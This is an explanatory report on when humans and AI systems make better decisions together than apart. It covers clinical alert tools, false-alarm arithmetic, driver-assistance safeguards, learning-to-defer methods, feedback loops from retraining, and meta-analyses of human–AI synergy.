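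The program depends entirely on what the clinician types. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer examining a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The program displayed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If nobody had entered the boy's heart rate, the program would have had no basis for that alert.

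### Why most alarms can be false

Penda had to decide how serious a problem should be before it triggered a red alert. If a program raises too many alerts, people may start to ignore them all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need these measurements to choose tests and make a diagnosis. It became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because filling them all would have required its clinicians to change how they kept notes too much.

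Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. Consider a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a dangerous condition. At a sensitive setting, a detector catches 90% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it misses 10 ill patients and raises 495 false alarms. At a stricter setting, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%, so it misses 30 ill patients and raises 99 false alarms.

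| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| Strict | 70 | 99 | 30 | 41% |

The detector is quite good even at the sensitive setting, but about 85% of its alarms are false. Patients without the condition outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, *s* the share of those whom the detector catches and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly flags, then

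share of alarms that are true = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients had the condition, the same detector at its sensitive setting would raise 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be true. A detector that works well in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, can therefore be a nuisance in general screening.

Real detectors face the same problem. *P-WIN deployment* reports on a program that ran for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit without showing its alerts to staff. The program predicted sudden, critical deterioration, which is rare even there. Only 4% of its alerts were true, so staff would have had to assess about 25 patients for each real event. This was still significantly better than the comparison tool. Whether 25 assessments are worthwhile depends on how long each one takes and how much an early warning helps.

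A detector can raise frequent alarms and still miss many cases. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, in an evaluation at a large academic hospital, the Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays yet missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Lowering the alert threshold can reduce missed cases but increase false alarms, and it can't make a detector better at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

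### Supervising a car and steering with it

In supervisory control, the machine acts first and continues unless the person steps in. The driver of a Level 2 car overrides the automation by steering or braking after noticing a problem or getting a warning. The main risk is that an inattentive driver reacts too late.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that insurers fund, rates how well cars guard against this. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) sets time limits that start when the driver stops paying attention. For good ratings on attention reminders and emergency measures, a car must do the following:

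- within 10 seconds, warn the driver in two ways at once, such as with a light and a sound;
- within 20 seconds, add a third kind of warning or begin an emergency slowdown;
- within 35 seconds, begin the slowdown if it hasn't already;
- call for help, and keep steering until the driver takes over;
- after the driver has taken over, refuse to switch the assistance back on for the rest of the drive.

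At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35, so even the first warning may come too late for a sudden hazard.

IIHS also wants the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change. A car that proposes a lane change and waits for approval is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A car can therefore operate at a lower level of automation for lane changes than for ordinary steering.

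In shared control, the driver and the car act on the steering at the same time. A driver might move slightly to one side of the lane to avoid a pothole while the car continues to help steer. To test for this, an IIHS driver gently steers the car to within 30 cm of the lane's edge, holds it there for at least five seconds and lets go. The rating is good if the steering assistance stays on throughout. If the assistance pauses and returns within three seconds, the rating is acceptable if the car clearly alerts the driver to the change and marginal if it doesn't. If the driver has to switch the assistance back on, the rating is poor.

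IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports how four makers' systems responded in November 2024 when the driver steered away from the centre of the lane. Ford's and Nissan's systems kept assisting, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped. Tesla drivers had to switch assistance back on themselves. The General Motors system could restart by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

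IIHS also surveyed owners, and those whose assistance stayed on were more likely to say they would steer or hold the wheel in risky situations. But owners of all four makes tended to think their assistance stayed on, including those whose assistance stopped. A driver who wrongly believes this might steer around a pothole and then relax, leaving nobody steering the car.

### When either side may act first

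In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can act first, whereas in many other arrangements the designer decides this in advance. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for such systems. At the time, some researchers wanted software that acted on users' behalf, and others wanted better tools for users to control directly. Horvitz thought a good design could combine the two.

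His example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. Users could start it by clicking an icon. It also examined each message they opened and estimated the probability that they would want to use their calendar. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

The best choice depends on the probability that the user wants help and on the value of each outcome. Suppose that acting is worth 10 points if the user wants help and costs 10 if not. Asking first is worth 8 points if the user wants help, because answering takes time, and costs 2 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected values are:

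- acting: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*)
- asking: 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*)
- doing nothing: 0

The program's best option is to do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when *p* is above 0.8. These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should act at a lower value of *p*.

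Other principles concern timing and limiting the harm from a wrong guess. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. LookOut showed the whole week instead of guessing when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, and it withdrew if the user ignored its question.

AI Consult follows a similar pattern with its colours, leaving the clinician alone at green, offering advice at yellow and interrupting at red. Unlike LookOut, it never carries out the action itself.

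### How people and machines learn from each other

The people who use a program can also help to train it. LookOut started with about 1,000 example messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and collected more during use. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as relevant. This required no extra work from the user, but a program that learns this way should not count times when it opened the calendar itself, because it would then be training on its own guesses.

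In active learning, the program selects the cases it would probably learn most from and asks people to label them. Suppose developers have 100,000 unlabelled colonoscopy images and enough of a doctor's time to label 1,000. They can have the program select the images it finds hardest to classify, such as those to which it gives about a 50% chance of showing a polyp. The doctor labels these, the developers retrain the program, and the process repeats. This can take much less labelling than choosing images at random, but a program that confidently misclassifies flat polyps may never select them. Including some randomly chosen images helps to reveal such mistakes.

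Like active learning, deferral sends uncertain cases to a person, but it aims to get the present case right rather than to improve later decisions. A product can do both by retraining its model on the person's answers to deferred cases.

A program can also learn from corrections, but people don't correct every mistake. In the first section's invented example, if developers used the doctor's final decisions as labels, 16 of the 100 labels would be wrong, and ten of those would confirm the machine's mistakes.

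A program's advice can also change what happens to the patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital uses a model to decide which patients should receive a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and excludes anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds the treatment and the patient dies. The same happens to other such patients. Developers then retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts a 0% chance of survival for these patients. The records make the model look accurate, even though some of the patients might have lived with treatment.

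If a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Retraining on such records could teach the model to stop warning about the kind of patients its warnings had helped.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated the first kind of loop with intensive care records. They assumed the worst case, in which every patient the model wrongly predicted would die was recorded as having died, as though doctors had always stopped treatment on its advice. They retrained the model every year on the altered records, and it became worse at predicting who would have died without its influence. A threshold that wrongly flagged 19% of survivors at the start led to a worse model over time than one that flagged 9%.

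Even a low error rate can do considerable damage when deaths are rare. Adam and colleagues calculate that if 99% of patients would survive, wrongly flagging 1% of these patients would corrupt 0.99% of all records. Only 1% of patients would have died anyway, so the number of recorded deaths would almost double.

Doctors don't follow every prediction, so the effect in a real hospital should be smaller. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, a program that has predicted deterioration in patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020. When treatment succeeds, a correct warning looks false in the data used to retrain the program. Using a study of 100 consecutive alerts and retraining simulations, they estimated that these mislabelled cases changed a standard measure of accuracy by less than 2% at any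 one retraining, but the changes added up over time. Leaving out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate might help, although this would also discard real false alarms, which the program needs to learn from.

This loop did not arise during the Kenyan study of AI Consult because Penda did not retrain the model. Staff improved the program by rewriting its instructions and examples. The clinicians seem to have learned too. Among those who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. They may have learned to give better care or to write notes that satisfied the program.

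According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), retraining creates no loop of this kind if the new training data don't depend on the model's decisions. One way to get such data is to run the program silently for some clinicians, as Penda did with its comparison group. Because nobody acts on the program's advice during a silent run, the records are safer to use for retraining, but they can't show whether the advice would distort later records.

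## When a human and a machine together can beat both

A person who works with a more accurate machine can improve by copying its answers. Many studies have found that people do better with such a machine than without one, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the machine is more accurate, there is little reason to involve a person, apart from legal and ethical ones. Synergy is harder to achieve because the pair has to beat both the person and the machine working alone.

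### Three digits for each case

Campagner and colleagues code each case with three digits, which show in order whether the person's answer alone, the machine's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In the first section's invented example, the ten rescued errors are coded 011 and the six induced errors are coded 100.

Two of the eight codes, 001 and 110, did not occur in that example. In both, the person and the machine agree, but the person then changes the answer, for better (001) or for worse (110).

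Write P(101) for the share of cases coded 101, and so on. The final decision is right in 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the machine is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. The person alone is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111. Subtracting one accuracy from another cancels the codes they share:

- together minus machine = P(101) − P(010) + P(001) − P(110)
- together minus person = P(011) − P(100) + P(001) − P(110)

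Synergy means that both differences are above zero, which gives the condition that Campagner and colleagues prove:

- P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)
- P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The left side of the first line concerns cases in which the person overruled the machine. If the machine was wrong in more than half of them, the pair has what Campagner and colleagues call human correction. The left side of the second line concerns cases in which the person deferred to the machine. If the person's own answer was wrong in more than half of those, the pair has algorithmic correction. The right side is the net harm from changing answers on which both agreed. If no one changes such answers, the right side is zero, and synergy requires exactly these two kinds of correction.

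The invented doctor rejected wrong advice four times but right advice six times, so there was no human correction and the doctor did not beat the machine. The doctor still improved with the machine's help because algorithmic correction was present, with right advice followed ten times and wrong advice six times.

The condition makes no assumptions about how people think or how the machine works. It accounts for results already observed, so it can't predict whether a new product will achieve synergy, but it does show which kind of disagreement went badly.

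### Two sets of clinical records

In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, 12 radiologists judged knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system. Another was the study of bowel growths described in the first section, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), which used a real AI tool.

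| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong throughout | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Doctor rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Doctor followed right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Doctor followed wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Doctor rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
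| 111 | Right throughout | 947 | 6,464 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

On the knee scans, the radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the machine alone 80%, and the radiologists with the machine 77%. There were 47 rescued errors (46 + 1) and 32 induced errors (21 + 11), a net gain of 15 correct readings. The right side of the condition is 11 − 1 = 10. The first line fails badly, because 202 − 238 = −36, which is far below 10. The second line holds, because 46 − 21 = 25, which is above 10.

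The radiologists rejected 91% of the wrong advice, but also 84% of the right advice. They mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the advice was right. This self-anchoring hurt their performance far more than automation bias did.

For the bowel growths, the right side is 173 − 245 = −72, and both lines hold easily, at 954 − 251 = 703 and 827 − 540 = 287. These specialists followed 77% of the right advice and rejected 64% of the wrong advice. They made induced errors in 6.7% of readings, about three times the radiologists' rate. They still achieved synergy because they rescued errors in 10.1% of readings, compared with 3.0% for the radiologists. A low rate of induced errors can mean that people are ignoring the machine.

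Both groups would have scored much higher, 95% on the knee scans and 87% on the bowel growths, if they had always picked the right answer when either the doctor or the machine had it. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes this kind of score as a stricter benchmark, which compares the pair with whichever member did better on each case. Choosing between two answers can match that benchmark but never beat it. Even the bowel specialists fell short, with 80% against 87%. The benchmark is a useful measure of wasted information, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a program can't know in advance who will be right about each patient, so the better member's overall accuracy is a more practical comparison for that decision.

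### Seven datasets and the dominance trap

Doctors did better with the machine than alone in all seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined. In three of them, the doctors and machine together also did better than the machine alone.

| Task | Doctors alone | Machine | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | No |
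| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Yes |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | No |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | No |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Endoscopy: bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | Yes |

In all four datasets without synergy, the machine was more accurate than the doctors and human correction was missing. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap. They suggest that a strong machine can discourage people from stepping in to catch its mistakes.

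The more accurate the machine is compared with the person, the more often the person is wrong when the two disagree. A doctor who overrules the machine must then choose those cases more carefully just to be as accurate as the machine alone.

The psychological part of the explanation fits the counts less well. In the four datasets without synergy, the doctors rejected about 85% to 91% of the wrong advice and between 59% and 84% of the right advice. If they had stopped intervening, they would have accepted a lot of the wrong advice. These doctors intervened too often and would have scored higher by accepting more of the advice. The trap that Campagner and colleagues describe may well exist elsewhere, but these records are better evidence of self-anchoring.

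The ulcerative colitis study shows that a human and a machine can achieve synergy without appropriate reliance. Doctors there rejected right advice 345 times and followed it only 174 times. The pair still did better than either member, partly because the doctors rejected wrong advice 494 times. But more than half of their net improvement, 37 of 70 readings, came from changing answers the machine had agreed with, so in those cases its advice can't have pointed them to the right answer.

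There are other reasons for caution. Three of the seven datasets came from a single study. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, came from a study that used only 12 images, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect on the result. In all seven datasets, the doctors answered before seeing any advice, and people who see the advice from the start may behave differently.

Only the X-ray and bowel-growth studies used real AI systems, and both found synergy, compared with one of the five that used simulated advice. When researchers simulate a machine, they choose which cases it gets wrong, so their results can show how doctors respond to advice but not whether a real program would fail on the cases that doctors find difficult.

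### When the machine should pass a case on

In all these studies, a doctor settled every disagreement. With deferral, a rule instead decides for each case whether the machine or a person should answer.

The rule compares two chances. Let *m* be the machine's chance of being right about a particular case, *h* the person's chance, and *c* the cost of asking the person, measured on a scale where a mistake costs 1. If the machine decides, the expected cost is 1 − *m*. If the person decides, it is 1 − *h* + *c*. The machine should therefore pass the case on when

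*h* − *c* > *m*.

Suppose *c* is 0.05, so that asking a doctor 20 times costs as much as one mistake.

| Image | Machine's chance (*m*) | Doctor's chance (*h*) | *h* − *c* | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a common growth | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | Machine |
| Blurred picture | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Doctor |
| Rare growth that both find difficult | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Machine |

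A program that refers every image it is unsure about to a doctor can make the result worse, because the doctor may be less accurate than the program on some of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a type of melanoma, a skin cancer, that lacks the usual dark pigment and that a doctor might be even worse at detecting than the program.

Deferral can produce synergy when each side is better at a different kind of case. Imagine 500 images on which the machine is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, and another 500 on which the machine is right 70% of the time and the doctor 90%. The machine alone scores 82.5% and the doctor alone 85%. If there is no penalty for asking the doctor and each takes the images they are better at, together they score 92.5%.

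Ferrario summarises a 2022 result by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, who divided cases into types and assumed that the combined error rate for each type lies between the person's and the machine's. Under that assumption, the pair can't outperform both overall if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type, or if neither one's error rate varies between types. So knowing that a doctor is right 85% of the time overall doesn't help to design such a system unless one also knows how the doctor's errors are spread across types of case.

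Estimating *h* is difficult because the person may have information that the machine lacks. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has been losing weight, while the program has only the image. The program has to estimate from the image alone how often the doctor is right about cases that look similar.

### Teaching a machine to defer

Programs that can decline to answer go back to the 1950s. In the standard version, called rejection learning, the designer sets a fixed penalty for declining, as though whoever takes over were equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues replaced this with a penalty based on the person's actual errors in each case, and called the result learning to defer. They trained the program to improve the combined accuracy of its own answers and the person's.

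The researchers tested this on health insurance records and on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. Computer models stood in for the human decision-makers. In one test, the researchers gave the simulated judge extra information but reversed 30% of its predictions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the program. The best combinations still beat both the judge and the program. The program had learned to pass more of the older defendants to the judge, whose predictions about them were reliable.

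The judge's extra information was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which no real judge could know in advance. The test shows that a program can learn where its partner is reliable, but it gives little evidence of how much real courts would gain.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simpler way to train such a program. They treat "pass to the person" as one more possible answer. For each case, the program divides a total of 1 between the ordinary answers and passing, and chooses whichever gets the largest share. If *q*(*y*) is the share for the correct answer and *q*(pass) the share for passing, the penalty during training is

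−log *q*(*y*) − *r* log *q*(pass),

where *r* is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. With unlimited data and a flexible enough program, the shares that minimise the average penalty are

- for each answer, its probability of being correct, divided by 1 + *h*;
- for passing, *h* / (1 + *h*).

The machine's best answer has probability *m* of being correct, so its share is *m* / (1 + *h*). Passing gets the largest share exactly when *h* is greater than *m*, which is the rule above with no cost of asking. The method can also include that cost.

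A more obvious approach is to train one program to answer and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare the two to decide who answers. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fail. Suppose the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients, and the program is too simple to do well on both. If developers train the program on its own, they will fit it to all the patients, and it may do badly on both groups. If they train it together with the rule for deferring to the expert, they can fit it to only the patients the expert won't handle.

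They tested this on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert that was perfect on five categories and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, their method was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for training separately. In another test, the expert's answers came from labels real people had given to the same kind of photographs. People alone were right about 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The program classified about half the images itself and was right on 99.2% of those.

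A combination can also be less fair than either the human or the machine alone. Mozannar and Sontag had programs identify hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and measured the gap between the rates at which harmless tweets in African-American English and other harmless tweets were wrongly flagged. The gap was 23 percentage points for a program alone and 3 points for a simulated moderator. When the researchers combined the two by training two models separately and comparing the models' confidence, the gap grew to 45 points. Their own method did not reduce the gap significantly.

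All these methods need records of what people decided on cases where the right answer is known. More recent work, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), also allows for the possibility that the available experts may change. The experiments also assume that people answer a deferred case as they would have without deferral, even though deferral leaves them with a harder mix of cases.

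### Partners who fail on different cases

A team can use a formula to combine the human's and the machine's answers instead of choosing one member to answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used this approach to study how much it matters that people and machines make different mistakes. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same photographs. Almost nobody recognised some of the images that most of the programs got right, and everyone recognised others that most of the programs got wrong.

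In the researchers' statistical model, each member, whether a person or a program, has a hidden score for every category, and the correct category tends to score higher. The model estimates the correlation, *ρ*, between two members' scores. It was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. Two members with similar scores will tend to make the same mistakes, although *ρ* is not quite the same as error correlation.

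For two equally capable members, the model's formula reduces to

strength of the pair = strength of one member × √(2 / (1 + *ρ*)),

where strength measures how clearly the correct category stands out from the others. At *ρ* = 0.7, a second member adds 8% to the strength. At *ρ* = 0.4, it adds 20%. A person might therefore gain more from a program than from an equally good colleague.

The benefit depends on the person and the program having fairly similar accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of programs, which is a different test from synergy. The mixed pair did better only when the difference in accuracy between person and program fell within a fairly narrow range. That range would be wider, but still limited, if the scores of people and programs were unrelated.

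Confidence also helped. On the most distorted images, combining only the answers gave 64% accuracy. Adding both members' confidence and correcting for each one's habitual mistakes raised it to 75%. But a formula combined the answers, and nobody in the experiment saw a program's answer. The results therefore show how much useful information the two sets of answers contain, but not how well a person would use it.

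A human and a machine that make different mistakes can gain from working together, but only if somebody recognises which of them is right. The clinical records suggest that people can waste a lot of this potential gain. The error correlation, which can be calculated directly from the counts, is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for identical ones. It was 0.36 for the bowel growths and only 0.04 for the knee scans. The radiologists therefore had more to gain from the machine, but only the bowel specialists achieved synergy.

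Newer programs seem to offer this opportunity too. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors and AI models. When the models failed, doctors often knew the right diagnosis. In this study too, researchers combined the answers by computer.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a limit on how correlated the human's and the AI's errors can be if the team is to outperform both. Their simple formula for this limit is an approximation for equally accurate partners who do little better than chance, and it does not support their remark that near-perfect partners need almost unrelated errors.

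### Why no fixed rule is always safe

It would be convenient to have a rule for combining answers that a hospital could apply without studying its own doctors and programs first. Following whoever is more confident seems reasonable, as does averaging their probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no such rule is safe in every situation. Their theorem assumes the following:

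- The question has two possible answers, and every mistake counts equally.
- Each member gives a calibrated probability, so that among all the cases to which it gives 80%, the answer is yes in exactly 80%.
- A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a final answer. It uses no other information and involves no chance.
- The rule must never do worse than the least accurate member, in any possible situation with calibrated members.

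The last requirement is much weaker than synergy, yet the only rules that meet it always follow the same member, except that they may follow another member who is completely certain.

An invented group of 34 patients shows how a sensible rule can go wrong. The table gives the probability of disease according to the doctor and the machine.

| Patients | Actually ill? | Doctor | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
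| 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 80% to 15 patients, of whom 12 are ill. If each calls a patient ill when the probability is above 50%, each makes five mistakes. Suppose the hospital instead follows whoever is more confident. When one gives 40% and the other 80%, it uses the 80%, which is further from 50%. This happens with six patients, all of them healthy, so the pair makes six mistakes, one more than either member alone. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result.

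The 80% is correct on average, but not for the patients to whom the other member gives 40%. Calibration describes how reliable each member is separately, but combining their predictions requires knowing how reliable each one is when the other disagrees. Complete certainty is the only exception, because a calibrated member who gives 100% is right whatever anyone else thinks. Peng and colleagues suggest a cautious arrangement based on this exception, in which one member makes the decisions and the other overrules only obvious mistakes. People who feel certain are sometimes wrong, however, so the theorem's guarantee for this arrangement does not hold in practice.

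Past records can solve the problem. A hospital that had kept track of similar patients would notice that a 40% and an 80% together always meant a healthy patient, and a rule based on that pattern would make no mistakes in this group. Learning to defer uses the same kind of records, as did Steyvers and colleagues when they fitted their model to images with known answers. Peng and colleagues note that combining can work without such records if the members' mistakes are independent, but nobody can guarantee this for a person and a machine.

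The theorem does not rule out synergy in any particular clinic. It also leaves open what happens with more than two possible answers, or when only certain kinds of situation can arise. Averaging can be safe if the aim is accurate probabilities and large errors count more heavily than small ones. With squared error, for instance, the average never does worse than the worst member.

A doctor who reads a scan alongside a program doesn't have to follow a fixed rule either. The doctor can look at the scan again and may notice that a shadow caused the program's error. The two probabilities don't contain this information about the case. But the knee radiologists could also look again, and they still rejected most of the correct advice.

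## Experiments comparing the pair with each member alone

Seven clinical datasets, three of which showed synergy, are too few to show how common synergy is. Estimating that requires experiments on many kinds of task, each measuring the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments on tasks such as classifying images and writing code. Many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures, so together they produced 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

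### Putting different scores on one scale

One experiment may count correct diagnoses while another measures errors in predicted house prices. Hedges' *g* puts such results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

*g* = (average of the pair − average of the comparison) / standard deviation × correction for small samples.

Suppose people score 74 on average with a machine and 70 without one, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure, so the correction for 20 people in each group multiplies it by about 0.98, giving a *g* of 0.39. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

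On average, the pair did worse than whichever member was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). The usual result was therefore augmentation without synergy. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means that the average person with a machine would outscore about 74% of people without one.

The figure of 0.64 may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over the person alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the pair with its better member. The results also varied enormously, and almost none of that variation came from chance differences in who took part, so the average poorly predicts how any particular product will perform.

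### Who was better alone, and at what

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for moderators, features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. Two stood out.

| Type of experiment | Pair compared with the better member (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
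| Creating something, such as text or an image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

They illustrate the first moderator with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw each item with the machine's prediction, and the machine was equally accurate in both tasks below.

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
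| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If participants had accepted all the machine's answers on 100 hotel reviews, they would have got 73 right. They got 69, so they must have introduced four more mistakes than they corrected when they overruled the machine. With the birds, where the machine also made 27 mistakes, they must have corrected at least 17 of them.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the example, since people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging whether the machine is wrong. But this is a hypothesis, and a strong machine is also harder to beat. People improved most on their own performance when the machine was the better member, by 0.74 on average, yet those pairs still did much worse than the machine alone.

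The evidence on creative tasks is weaker. The average of the 34 effect sizes was not significantly different from zero, although it was significantly higher than the average for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between person and machine. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the machine, whereas in most of the decision experiments each made the whole decision and the person then chose the final answer. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each member in advance, too few to show whether this helps. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

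Most of the machines in these experiments classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images, and the search for studies ended only a few months after the release of GPT-4. Machines have since become better than people at more tasks, so if the first moderator still holds, more work now falls into the category where pairs did worst.

### Results with generative AI

The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results as of 26 October 2026, based on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53 [0.45 to 0.61]) but worse than the better member of the pair working alone (*g* = −0.35 [−0.52 to −0.18]).

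The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduces it to −0.20. The figure is therefore not good evidence that the gap has widened since 2024, but there is no sign that more capable machines have closed it. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

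Pairs came closer to synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which supports the idea that dividing the work helps. However, the researchers tested many moderators without adjusting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The update also found that the AI alone clearly outperformed people at decisions, while the two did about equally well at creative tasks, so some of the apparent advantage of creative work in the 2024 results may come from the members being more evenly matched.

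The agents could have misread some papers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. A second AI system, from a different company, rechecked 30 and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Results in medicine are similar but less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Help from a model improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26–36% of them contained factual errors. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

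### Whether people had a chance to learn

A person can learn when to trust a machine by finding out afterwards which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little opportunity to discover where the machine was weak.

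The table shows the average *g* compared with the better member, with 95% intervals.

| Experiments | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those in which the machine explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations were associated with worse results when people got no feedback, and possibly with synergy when they did. For example, a program might highlight the phrases that made it call a hotel review fake. People who never find out whether the review was fake may be convinced by misleading highlights, while those who get the right answer after each review can learn which kinds of highlight to ignore.

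Among experiments with explanations, the Bayes factor for an effect of feedback was 21, meaning that the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. Across all experiments it was only 2.4, which is weak evidence. The stronger result depends on just 24 effect sizes with both feedback and explanations, and their average could still be zero. No experiment assigned some participants to get feedback and others to get none, so the experiments with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways that affected the results.

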